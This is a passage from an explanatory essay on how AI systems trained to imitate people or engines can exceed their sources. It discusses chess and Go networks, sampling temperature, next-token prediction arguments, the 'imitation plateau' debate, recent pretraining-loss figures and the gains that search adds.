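Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, also started with Lichess games (10 million), but ignored the moves people had chosen. For each of the 530 million positions, they had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without looking at any later position.

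The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level (grandmaster is the highest title in chess). It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this may be because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups seldom play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and because programs may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely. The network also had some help from Stockfish, because it tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%, the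 researchers checked with Stockfish and, if its evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's move.

Both projects used games from the same website and probably similar numbers of positions. If Maia's training games averaged as many positions as its test games, each Maia network was trained on about 600 million. But the projects differed in more than the source of their labels.

| | Maia | Ruoss and colleagues |
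|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | The people playing | Stockfish 16 |
| Labels for each position | The move played and the result of the game | A chance of winning for every legal move, about 29 on average |
| Input | The position and the last six moves by each player | The position alone |
| Type of network | Convolutional, which builds up a view of the board from small areas | Transformer |
| Choice of move | The most probable human move | The move with the highest estimated chance of winning |
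| Main test | Human moves predicted | Games and puzzles |

Ruoss and colleagues measured the effect of one of these differences by training small networks in several ways on Stockfish's labels. One version learned only Stockfish's best move in each position, which is ordinary imitation. Another learned the chance of winning for every move. The imitator was 492 Elo points weaker when both trained on the same games, and 252 points weaker when both had the same number of labels. Unlike a record of the best move, ratings for every move show which moves are bad and how bad they are. Some of the advantage over Maia probably comes from the kind of label and not just from Stockfish's strength. Neither project trained the same network on both human moves and engine moves, so their results can't separate the two effects.

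The 2299 rating against programs was also about 400 points below the 2713 rating of the Stockfish version that supplied the labels. Ruoss and colleagues expect that this method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", the engine that supplies the labels. Their networks seem to have fallen short of that limit for reasons other than label quality. A small network solved no more puzzles when it was trained on better labels, made by giving Stockfish ten times as long to rate each move. Larger networks and more data did help.

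A better design also helped. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a transformer on 500 million games that an earlier Leela program had played against itself while searching 600 positions a move. They built in more information about how the squares of a chessboard relate to each other. Playing its most probable move, their network was rated 2347, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest, and it needed about a thirtieth of the computation. It was also trained by imitation, on a fixed set of recorded games, but the player it imitated was far stronger than any person.

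More recently, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how well such copies perform outside their training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, they trained a network of the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' largest on Stockfish's best moves alone. On ordinary positions, the network always made a legal move and chose Stockfish's top move 56% of the time. On starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, it still made a legal move 96% of the time but matched Stockfish's top move only 23% of the time.

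Part of that drop may occur because many moves are about equally good at the start of a game. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time, but a random move would be among them about half the time, since a starting position has only about 20 legal moves. In a more extreme test, on boards with up to 15 white knights, the network's moves were legal 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. In full games of Chess960, the network adapted somewhat but was weaker than engines that search.

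## How a model trained only on human data can beat the people behind it

The proof that a copy can't outscore its best source applies only to a network that picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it has learned. In the three-move position, such a network plays the good move, A, 60% of the time and the bad moves, B and C, 20% each, so it averages 0.6 points, the same as each player. If it always plays its most likely move, A, instead, it scores 1 point without further training.

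Developers can move gradually between these two ways of choosing with a setting called temperature, written τ. It changes the learned probabilities p before the network draws a move:

p_τ(a | s) = p(a | s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b | s)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which takes A from 60% to 82%. At 0.1, A has more than 99.99%. Temperatures above 1 do the opposite, and at 2 A falls to 46%. (The formula in Zhang and colleagues' proofs is slightly different, but it also puts all the probability on the likeliest move as τ approaches 0.)

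### Individual errors and shared errors

Choosing the most likely move works like a vote among the people in the data, so it fails when the most popular move is a mistake. Suppose 10% of players find the best move in a position, while 60% play a natural-looking move that loses a pawn and 30% play another weak move. A network that samples from these probabilities plays the best move one time in ten. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays that move about one time in 46, and it never does if it always chooses the most likely move. Lowering the temperature makes the network worse in this position, and the players who see the best move outplay it.

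The best move can be the most common choice even when only a minority of players choose it, if the others make different mistakes. One of Zhang and colleagues' proofs covers a group of specialists, each of whom always finds the best move in their own kind of position and picks at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and 20 legal moves, the best move in any position gets 14.5% of the probability and each of the others gets 4.5%. Every specialist finds the best move 14.5% of the time overall. A network that picks moves according to the probabilities it learned does no better, but one that always plays its most likely move finds the best move every time.

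A model can surpass a player even if it learned only from that player's moves. Someone might pick a random move 40% of the time and the best move otherwise. With 20 legal moves, they would play the best one 62% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. A network that learned these probabilities exactly and always played the most likely move would make no mistakes. More generally, Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at some low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always playing the most likely move does.

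For answers that are numbers, such as estimates of a distance, averaging follows a simple formula. If everyone's answer contains the same shared error b, plus an independent individual error with an average of zero and a variance of s², then the average of m answers has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/m

If people share an error of 2 km and their individual errors are typically 6 km, the expected squared error is 40 km² for one person, 7.6 km² for the average of ten people and about 4.4 km² for the average of a hundred. It never falls below 4 km², however many people are included, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

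### Chess networks that beat their players

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on chess, using transformers with 50 million weights and about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained three networks, each only on games by players rated up to a certain level: 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character of a game written in standard chess notation, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

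The researchers first rated three weakened settings of Stockfish at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play several hundred games against Maia programs on Lichess. To rate the networks, they had each one play 100 games against each setting, and repeated this at temperatures from 0.001, where a network nearly always plays its most likely move, to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games with player ratings capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1000 about 95% of the time. These two networks passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The third network, trained on games with ratings capped at 1500, did not pass its cap at any temperature.

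To find the source of the extra strength, the researchers then took 100 games that the first network played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish setting. For each move the network made, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning after the move | 37.8% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
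| Move was Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Move was in Stockfish's top three | 44.0% | 47.8% | 54.3% |
| Move was in Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 60.4% | 66.9% |

The average gain was only about 2 percentage points a move. Most of it came from a small number of positions, and in some of these the lower temperature added more than 5 points. This fits how weak players tend to lose. They play reasonably for most of the game and then make one serious mistake. The vote removes these mistakes if different players make different ones.

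Zhang and colleagues suspected that the third network failed because its data were less varied. They measured variety by the normalised entropy of the moves that people played in a position x:

H(x) = −Σ_y f(y | x) · log₂ f(y | x) / log₂ |Y|

Here f(y | x) is the share of people who played move y, and |Y| is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if people choose every legal move equally often. For the three-move position it is 0.87. On average, H was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500. The researchers' explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, while a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. Players rated 1500 would then mostly make the same mistakes as each other.

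The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers could calculate H only for positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 in each set of games. This excludes nearly all middlegame positions, which occur only once. The comparison also rests on three networks, none of which got far past 1500. A network of this size that plays without seeing a board may have a limit near that level whatever games it learns from.

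The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial problem, where five experts who made random errors labelled 10,000 points. A network trained on the labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough from each other and the temperature was low. Language models with 163 million to 7 billion weights also answered questions about Wikipedia articles better at lower temperatures, but that experiment did not compare them with the people who wrote their training text.

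Sampling at low temperature made these chess networks much better than the players they learned from, but a rating of 1500 is only about average on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Combining what different people know

Cunningham describes five ways an imitator can beat the people it imitates. The first is averaging and the second is specialisation. People write mostly about what they know, so a language model that predicts the typical answer will tend to predict an entomologist's answer to a question about insects and a Ukrainian's answer to a question about Ukraine. It can then do better than any one of its sources across many subjects without beating any of them in their own. The averaging proof leaves out this weighting towards people who know the subject.

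Specialisation works badly when the people who write most about a subject know the least about it. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as though astrology were true. If everyone wrote about everything, a model would end up near the average of their beliefs and do worse than each expert in their own field. He suggests that later training could cause a milder form of this problem, since developers often fine-tune models on answers by paid writers who are not experts.

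The third mechanism, interpolation, can produce answers that none of the sources could give. For example, a machine might have three switches and a dial, where each switch adds its own fixed amount to the reading when it is up and subtracts it when it is down. Anna sees that the dial shows 10 with all three switches up and 6 with only the second one down, so the second switch must be worth 2. Ben sees 10 with all three up and 4 with only the third one down, so the third must be worth 3. Neither can tell what the dial shows when the second and third are both down. A system trained on both records can subtract twice 2 and twice 3 from 10 to get 0.

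Cunningham's evidence for interpolation is suggestive. GPT-3 answered questions and wrote text fairly well in Catalan, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text, about 35 million words. GPT-3 could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. In principle, a model could also translate between two languages even if no living person speaks both, but Cunningham knew of no confirmed case. He also had not found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no human could.

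The fourth mechanism depends on priors, the assumptions about likely patterns that a learner brings to its data. Because its priors differ, a network may draw better conclusions than a person from the same observations. Researchers have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas beat experts at some clinical judgments based on a few measurements. But these formulas learn from actual outcomes, and Cunningham found no clear example of a language model that beat people because of its priors.

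The fifth is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. Many people can recognise a persuasive speech or a beautiful picture but can't produce one. A network that has learned to predict their judgments can try many candidates and keep the one it predicts they will like best. Most of the evidence comes from models that developers trained on human ratings, which goes beyond imitation. In one experiment people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may have been aiming at a different standard.

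Averaging and specialisation are enough for a system to pass the first three of Cunningham's four tests (the third is beating the best single person). To pass the fourth, beating whoever is best on each question, an imitator would need one of his other three mechanisms, and his evidence for those is much weaker. In the essay, last revised in April 2024, he attributes part of this gap in evidence to benchmarks that treat human answers as correct.

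### Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it

Cunningham's mechanisms start from what people know, but another argument starts from the task of prediction. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of web pages with games between two copies of the chess engine Stockfish. People put the games online, but a model that predicted the moves perfectly would have to play as well as Stockfish. A commenter gives the results sections of scientific papers as another example, since a model has to predict from the description of an experiment what the researchers learned by running it.

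Yudkowsky gave this argument its best-known name in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT). One of his examples is a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Anyone with a calculator can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that is given the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, and for large numbers factoring is far harder than multiplying. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than its writer had.

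The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a longer example. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night. Johannes Kepler later used the records to work out that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never discovered. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model trained only on texts written up to 1601, which has to predict each position before Brahe writes it down. Because the model can't look at the sky as Brahe did, it has to calculate the positions, so training would strengthen whatever parts of the network were best at working out how planets move.

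The loss formula shows roughly how strong this pressure is. Suppose a rough rule of thumb gives the correct figure in Brahe's journal a probability of 1%, and a model that had worked out the orbits would give it 50%. Working out the orbits would then reduce the loss on that token from 4.6 to 0.7. If one token in a million is of this kind, the average loss over the whole training text falls by about 0.000004. Training therefore pushes the model towards working out the orbits, but the gain is tiny compared with what it can get from learning ordinary facts and grammar. The model may also find an easier way to predict the figures, such as extending the pattern of the last few entries.

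Something like this seems to have happened in studies, mentioned by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. They accept that current methods may not be enough for a model to outdo its teachers this way, and argue only that nothing in principle prevents it. The LessWrong post similarly concedes that a given network design might be unable to hold a strong chess engine.

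A model that had learned more than the people who wrote its training data might not show it when asked a question. Cunningham compares two prompts about where Venus will be on 16 June. If the prompt is a question followed by a space for the answer, the model should predict what a person would reply, including the person's errors. If the prompt is instead "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best prediction is what an observer would have seen. The same model could give an ordinary answer to the first prompt and a better-than-human one to the second.

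### Asking for someone better

A prompt can also describe someone more capable than the people who wrote the training data. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that predicting the next token could at best match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask the model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but a model that understood how ordinary people's thoughts lead to their words might work out how that person would behave. He expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

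Users of Maia-2 already ask for a level of skill that is in the data when they choose a rating. Sutskever proposes asking for skill beyond the highest rating in the data, which is harder. Suppose 40% of players rated 1000 find the best move in a certain position, 50% of those rated 1500 and 60% of those rated 2000. If the trend continued, 80% of players rated 3000 would find it, and a network could learn to extend the line without seeing any games at that level.

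A network can extend a trend only if the trend exists, and Maia-2 showed a steady rise in only about a quarter of sampled positions. Where players at every level miss the best move, the trend is flat at zero and extending it doesn't help. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed a more extreme version, in which the prompt announces a thoroughly checked proof of a famous problem that was then open, and the model has to continue the text. If the model predicts that such a proof will appear on the internet one day, the most likely continuation is a correct proof, but the model still has to be able to find one.

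Sutskever's argument also faces an objection based on how developers choose their data. They train language models on human text rather than random video or radio signals because people have already explored the world and written down what they found. That makes text an unusually rich source, but it holds much less about what nobody has explored. To go far beyond that text, a model would have to observe the world directly and would learn less from each example.

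### The imitation plateau

When GPT-3 was the leading language model, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), described an "imitation plateau", a scenario in which progress stalls near human level for a while. The idea relies on a distinction from learning theory. A problem is realizable for a learner if the learner can represent an explanation that is exactly right. A human mind is complicated, but a network with enough computing power might be able to represent one. The world as a whole is far too complicated for a network to represent exactly.

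A learning method that works well only on realizable problems could therefore learn to copy a human mind. Using human reasoning, it could cope with a world it could not have made sense of by itself, and it would come close to human level while still lacking some ingredient of human intelligence. More computing power would not easily take it much further. Kosoy still expected some superhuman performance, because developers could run the copy faster than a person, reduce the noise in its behaviour or simulate someone on a good day. During this plateau, AI would automate a great deal of work, but its abilities would rise little. The plateau would end when researchers, perhaps with AI's help, found the missing ingredients, and progress after that might be very fast.

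Another participant in the discussion replied that amplification would soon end the plateau. Amplification means combining many copies of a model, or giving one copy much more time, and then training a new model on the better work that results. On this view, the main weakness of internet text is that it leaves out most of people's slow, deliberate thinking. Models close to human level could write out that kind of thinking for the next model to learn from.

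Kosoy objected that a group of copies working together may be too complicated for the next model to learn, just as the world was. Kosoy also objected that an imitator can't tell which parts of a train of thought matter for reaching the goal and which are incidental, such as the choice between two phrasings of the same idea, so it has to learn to predict all of them. That may be much harder than reaching the goal.

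The other participant then argued that a plateau would be stable only if developers could not run the copies much faster than people and the copies stayed less effective than very intelligent humans. Otherwise the copies would speed up research, including AI research. Kosoy accepted that the plateau might be short and that spare computing power was the main factor. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the first human-level copies would probably already be faster than people.

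Kosoy also suggested that a shortage of the right data might make a plateau last longer. Text from average people might be enough to automate many jobs, but copying a good AI researcher would need examples from a much smaller group. The amount of data needed might also grow with the length of coherent thought a task requires, and research requires long stretches of it.

Developers have since used parts of both arguments. They train models on worked reasoning, including reasoning written by other models, and the s1 experiment shows how much a thousand such examples can help. They also train models on whether the answer was right, which lets a model learn which parts of its reasoning matter. A model trained this way no longer learns by imitation alone, so its progress is a poor test of Kosoy's scenario. Pretraining loss is a better test because it measures only how well a model predicts text.

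### Pretraining loss since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are the average cross-entropy loss per token, also called log-perplexity, on OpenAI code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the three models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

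*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

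The faster fall in loss is evidence that prediction has not already plateaued, though the slow years before it look more like a plateau. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

The slow years may have come from OpenAI's trouble scaling up pretraining. A LessWrong user, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to do so for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions. If they are right, the slow years had little to do with any limit on what a model can learn from human text.

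Data may matter more than methods, as Kosoy's last suggestion implies. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Much of the progress came from choosing better text to imitate, and finding better text may become harder as developers use up the best of it. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, however, and did not cover the acceleration of 2026.

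The acceleration could also be partly an artefact. Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could make the older and newer figures hard to compare.

Taken at face value, the curve still can't show when a model passed human level at prediction, because OpenAI gives no human score on the same code. The lowest possible loss is not the human level either. The loss L splits into two parts:

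L = H + D

The loss is the sum of H, the entropy of the text, which even a perfect predictor would have, and D, which a better model could remove. Pachocki says that H is unknown. If H were 0.6, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of D. If H were 0.3, it would have removed about a quarter. He expects that as the loss approaches H, smaller falls will correspond to larger gains in ability.

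A model would not become better than people just by reaching the floor. In the three-move position, the floor is the entropy, 0.95, and a network that reaches it plays the bad moves exactly as often as the two players did. A lower loss means closer imitation, including of people's mistakes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar caution from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. The case for superhuman ability depends on Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text closely enough requires understanding whatever produced it.

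Pachocki's account of the mathematics results fits that argument. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs started when it moved to the model with a loss of about 0.76. But a model's abilities also depend on what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published his company's own loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on an index of many benchmarks. The figures for four OpenAI models are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article.

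| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also predicted text almost equally well, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

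The two kinds of measure also differ for 2026, when OpenAI's loss figures show a sharp break in the trend but two broad capability indices do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR suggest, only as a hypothesis, that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

OpenAI's post gives no results for the 0.76 model before its later training. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics whether the model gained its better-than-human ability in pretraining, with later training only bringing it out, or in the later training itself.

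## Adding search to a network trained on human moves

A network that always plays its most likely move evaluates each position in a single pass. A program can often get better moves from the same network by using search, which tries several moves, follows each for a few turns and compares the resulting positions. Search leaves the network's weights unchanged. It helps because the effects of a move are easier to evaluate once they are on the board. For example, a network may wrongly favour a capture that loses a large group of stones six moves later, but still rate the position after those six moves as bad.

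No program can check every continuation in Go, so AlphaGo used its networks to limit the search. The policy network steered it towards moves a strong player might consider, and the value network estimated who was winning without playing the game to its end.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches at every move. For each move a in position s, the program stores the policy network's probability P, the visit count N (how often the search has tried the move), and the average evaluation Q of the positions it led to. Q runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program repeats four steps, and each repetition is called a simulation.

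1. Select: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expand: it adds a new position to the tree, and the policy network gives a probability to each legal move there. AlphaGo did this only after about 40 simulations had reached the position.
3. Evaluate: AlphaGo judged the position at the edge in two ways and took the average. One was the value network's estimate. The other was the result of a rollout, a game played very quickly to the end by a much simpler policy. That policy matched only 24.2% of expert moves but chose each in 2 millionths of a second, against 3 thousandths for the policy network.
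4. Back up: the program adds 1 to N for every move on the path and updates each Q to include the new evaluation.

The score that decides which move to follow is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. AlphaGo set the constant c to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so Q counts for more and more. When it is the opponent's turn, Q is measured from the opponent's side, so the search also follows the opponent's best replies.

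Take again the network that gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, where their average results are −0.1, +0.1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every simulation returns exactly the average. After ten simulations the moves have 5, 3 and 2 visits, the same proportions as the network's probabilities. A's score is then −0.1 + 5 × 0.5 × √10 / 6, or 1.22. B's is 1.29 and C's is 1.05, so the next simulation goes to B. The visits then shift:

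| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 42 | 38 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 276 | 554 | 170 |
| 10,000 | 1,140 | 8,020 | 840 |

B overtakes A after about 150 simulations. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a single outlier evaluation can distort a move's average value more easily than its visit count.

### What each part of AlphaGo contributed

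DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, giving each 5 seconds a move on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. On the scale where Fan Hui was rated 2,908, Silver and colleagues reported these ratings:

| Source of move probabilities | Evaluation of positions | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, no search | None | 1,517 |
| Simple stone patterns | Rollouts | 1,457 |
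| Simple stone patterns | Value network | 1,655 |
| Simple stone patterns | Both | 2,077 |
| Policy network | Value network | 2,177 |
| Policy network | Rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network | Both | 2,890 |

Search guided only by simple patterns and rollouts was slightly weaker than the policy network playing without search.

The version with the policy network and rollouts shows what search can add to human examples, since both its policies had learned only from human games. It was about 900 points stronger than the policy network alone but still 492 points below Fan Hui, and would win about one game in 18 against him. Adding the value network, which had learned from self-play, raised the rating by another 474 points.

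Adding hardware raised AlphaGo's rating by less and less. The program was rated 2,181 with one graphics processor and 2,890 with eight. Spreading the search over many machines with 176 graphics processors raised the rating to 3,140, and using 280 raised it only to 3,168.

The 176-processor version of AlphaGo won the formal match against Fan Hui 5–0. Fan Hui's two wins came in the five informal games, which had much shorter time limits. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because its networks were better at choosing positions and judging them.

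### The weaker policy that guided search better

DeepMind trained a policy network on human moves, then trained a copy of it further by reinforcement learning on game results. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, but AlphaGo was stronger when the original guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

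The selection formula shows why variety could matter. If a network gives A 98% and B and C 1% each, and their average results are still −0.1, +0.1 and 0, the bonus for B is so small that the search first tries it after about 80 simulations. B overtakes A after about 2,400 simulations, compared with 150 before. A confident network saves time when it is right, but the search takes much longer to correct its mistakes. The paper reports no experiment that isolates variety as the cause. The network trained on game results was still useful, because a value network trained on its games worked better than one trained on the human-trained network's games.

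### How much search adds

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested search on networks trained only on human games. For chess they used the Maia networks, and for Go they used a new network trained on about 73,000 professional games. With only 50 simulations a move, under some settings, a network with search won more than 90% of games against the same network without it, a gain of at least 380 Elo points. The network without search drew its moves at random from its probabilities, so part of the gain may come from removing random errors, as a low temperature does.

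Adding search also made the networks slightly better at predicting human moves. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for the Maia network trained on 1900-rated players, and from 57.8% to 58.5% in Go. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions worse. The constant c may explain the difference, because a larger c keeps the search closer to the network's own probabilities. At the smallest c that Jacob and colleagues tried, accuracy fell below that of the network alone.

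The largest measured gain from search comes from AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program that learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives its network an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most likely move without search, and 5,185 when it searched for 5 seconds a move. The network alone was nearly as strong as the complete system that had beaten Fan Hui, but by the Elo formula it would win only about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The moves chosen by search were so much better than the network's own that DeepMind also used the search's choices as training targets.

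Search added 2,130 points for AlphaGo Zero and 1,373 for the single-machine AlphaGo. Their hardware and search also differed, but a better network probably makes search more useful because it evaluates positions more accurately.

### Search in language models

Language models can use the same kind of search in board games. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model on game positions rated by engines. Tree search with this model reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with about 10,000 simulations for AlphaZero. They also trained the model to write out a search tree as text before choosing a move, and it played better when allowed a larger tree.

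Tree search has worked less well for general reasoning. DeepSeek reported that it couldn't get the method to work when developing R1. Study cards for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a former Google DeepMind researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, give two reasons. A Go position has at most 361 legal moves, but there is almost no limit to the ways a line of reasoning can continue. Judging whether a half-finished argument or program will succeed is also much harder than judging a Go position.

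Developers let a language model reason for longer, or have it produce many complete answers and pick one. Longer reasoning lets the model try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. In OpenAI's results for its o1 model, using about 100 times more computing per question raised the AIME score from around 20% to around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

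For many answers, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. If p is 1%, a hundred attempts contain a right answer 63% of the time and 500 attempts do so 99% of the time. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that the average p over a set of problems therefore overstates the benefit. If a model has a 10% chance on every problem, ten attempts each raise its coverage to 65%. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, coverage stays at 10%.

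Finding a right answer among many attempts requires a way to recognise it. Majority voting fails when most attempts contain the same mistake. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares voting with a trained checking model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. On puzzles where some of the 32 attempts were right and some wrong, voting picked a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the checker 3.1%.

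Even a small error rate in the checker removes much of the benefit of extra attempts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on 512 school arithmetic problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model. A perfect checker picked a right answer for 77.2% of the problems, which was every problem with at least one right answer among the 32. When the researchers reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, the figure fell to 53.1%. It fell to 28.7% with 30% reversed and to 21.1% with 50% reversed, which is no better than picking an answer at random. If only one of 32 answers is right, a checker that errs 10% of the time accepts about three wrong ones along with it.

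*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a checker's mistakes limit the success rate of large searches but barely affect small ones. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong. If the program submits an accepted answer at random, it succeeds 9.1% of the time with ten attempts, compared with 9.6% with a perfect checker. With a hundred attempts, it succeeds 44% of the time instead of 63%, and no number of attempts raises its success rate much above 50%.

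A formal proof checker is a nearly perfect test of whether a proof is correct, so mathematics suits very large searches. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of a model worked at once on a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI told groups of agents to explore different approaches, then shared the most useful findings between groups. The agents reached a proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens, and checking it in the proof language Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The model was also much stronger than OpenAI's earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how much the size of the search contributed.

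### Exchanging training for inference

Computation during use (inference) can partly replace computation during training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks by self-play and had them play with search trees of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a player reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

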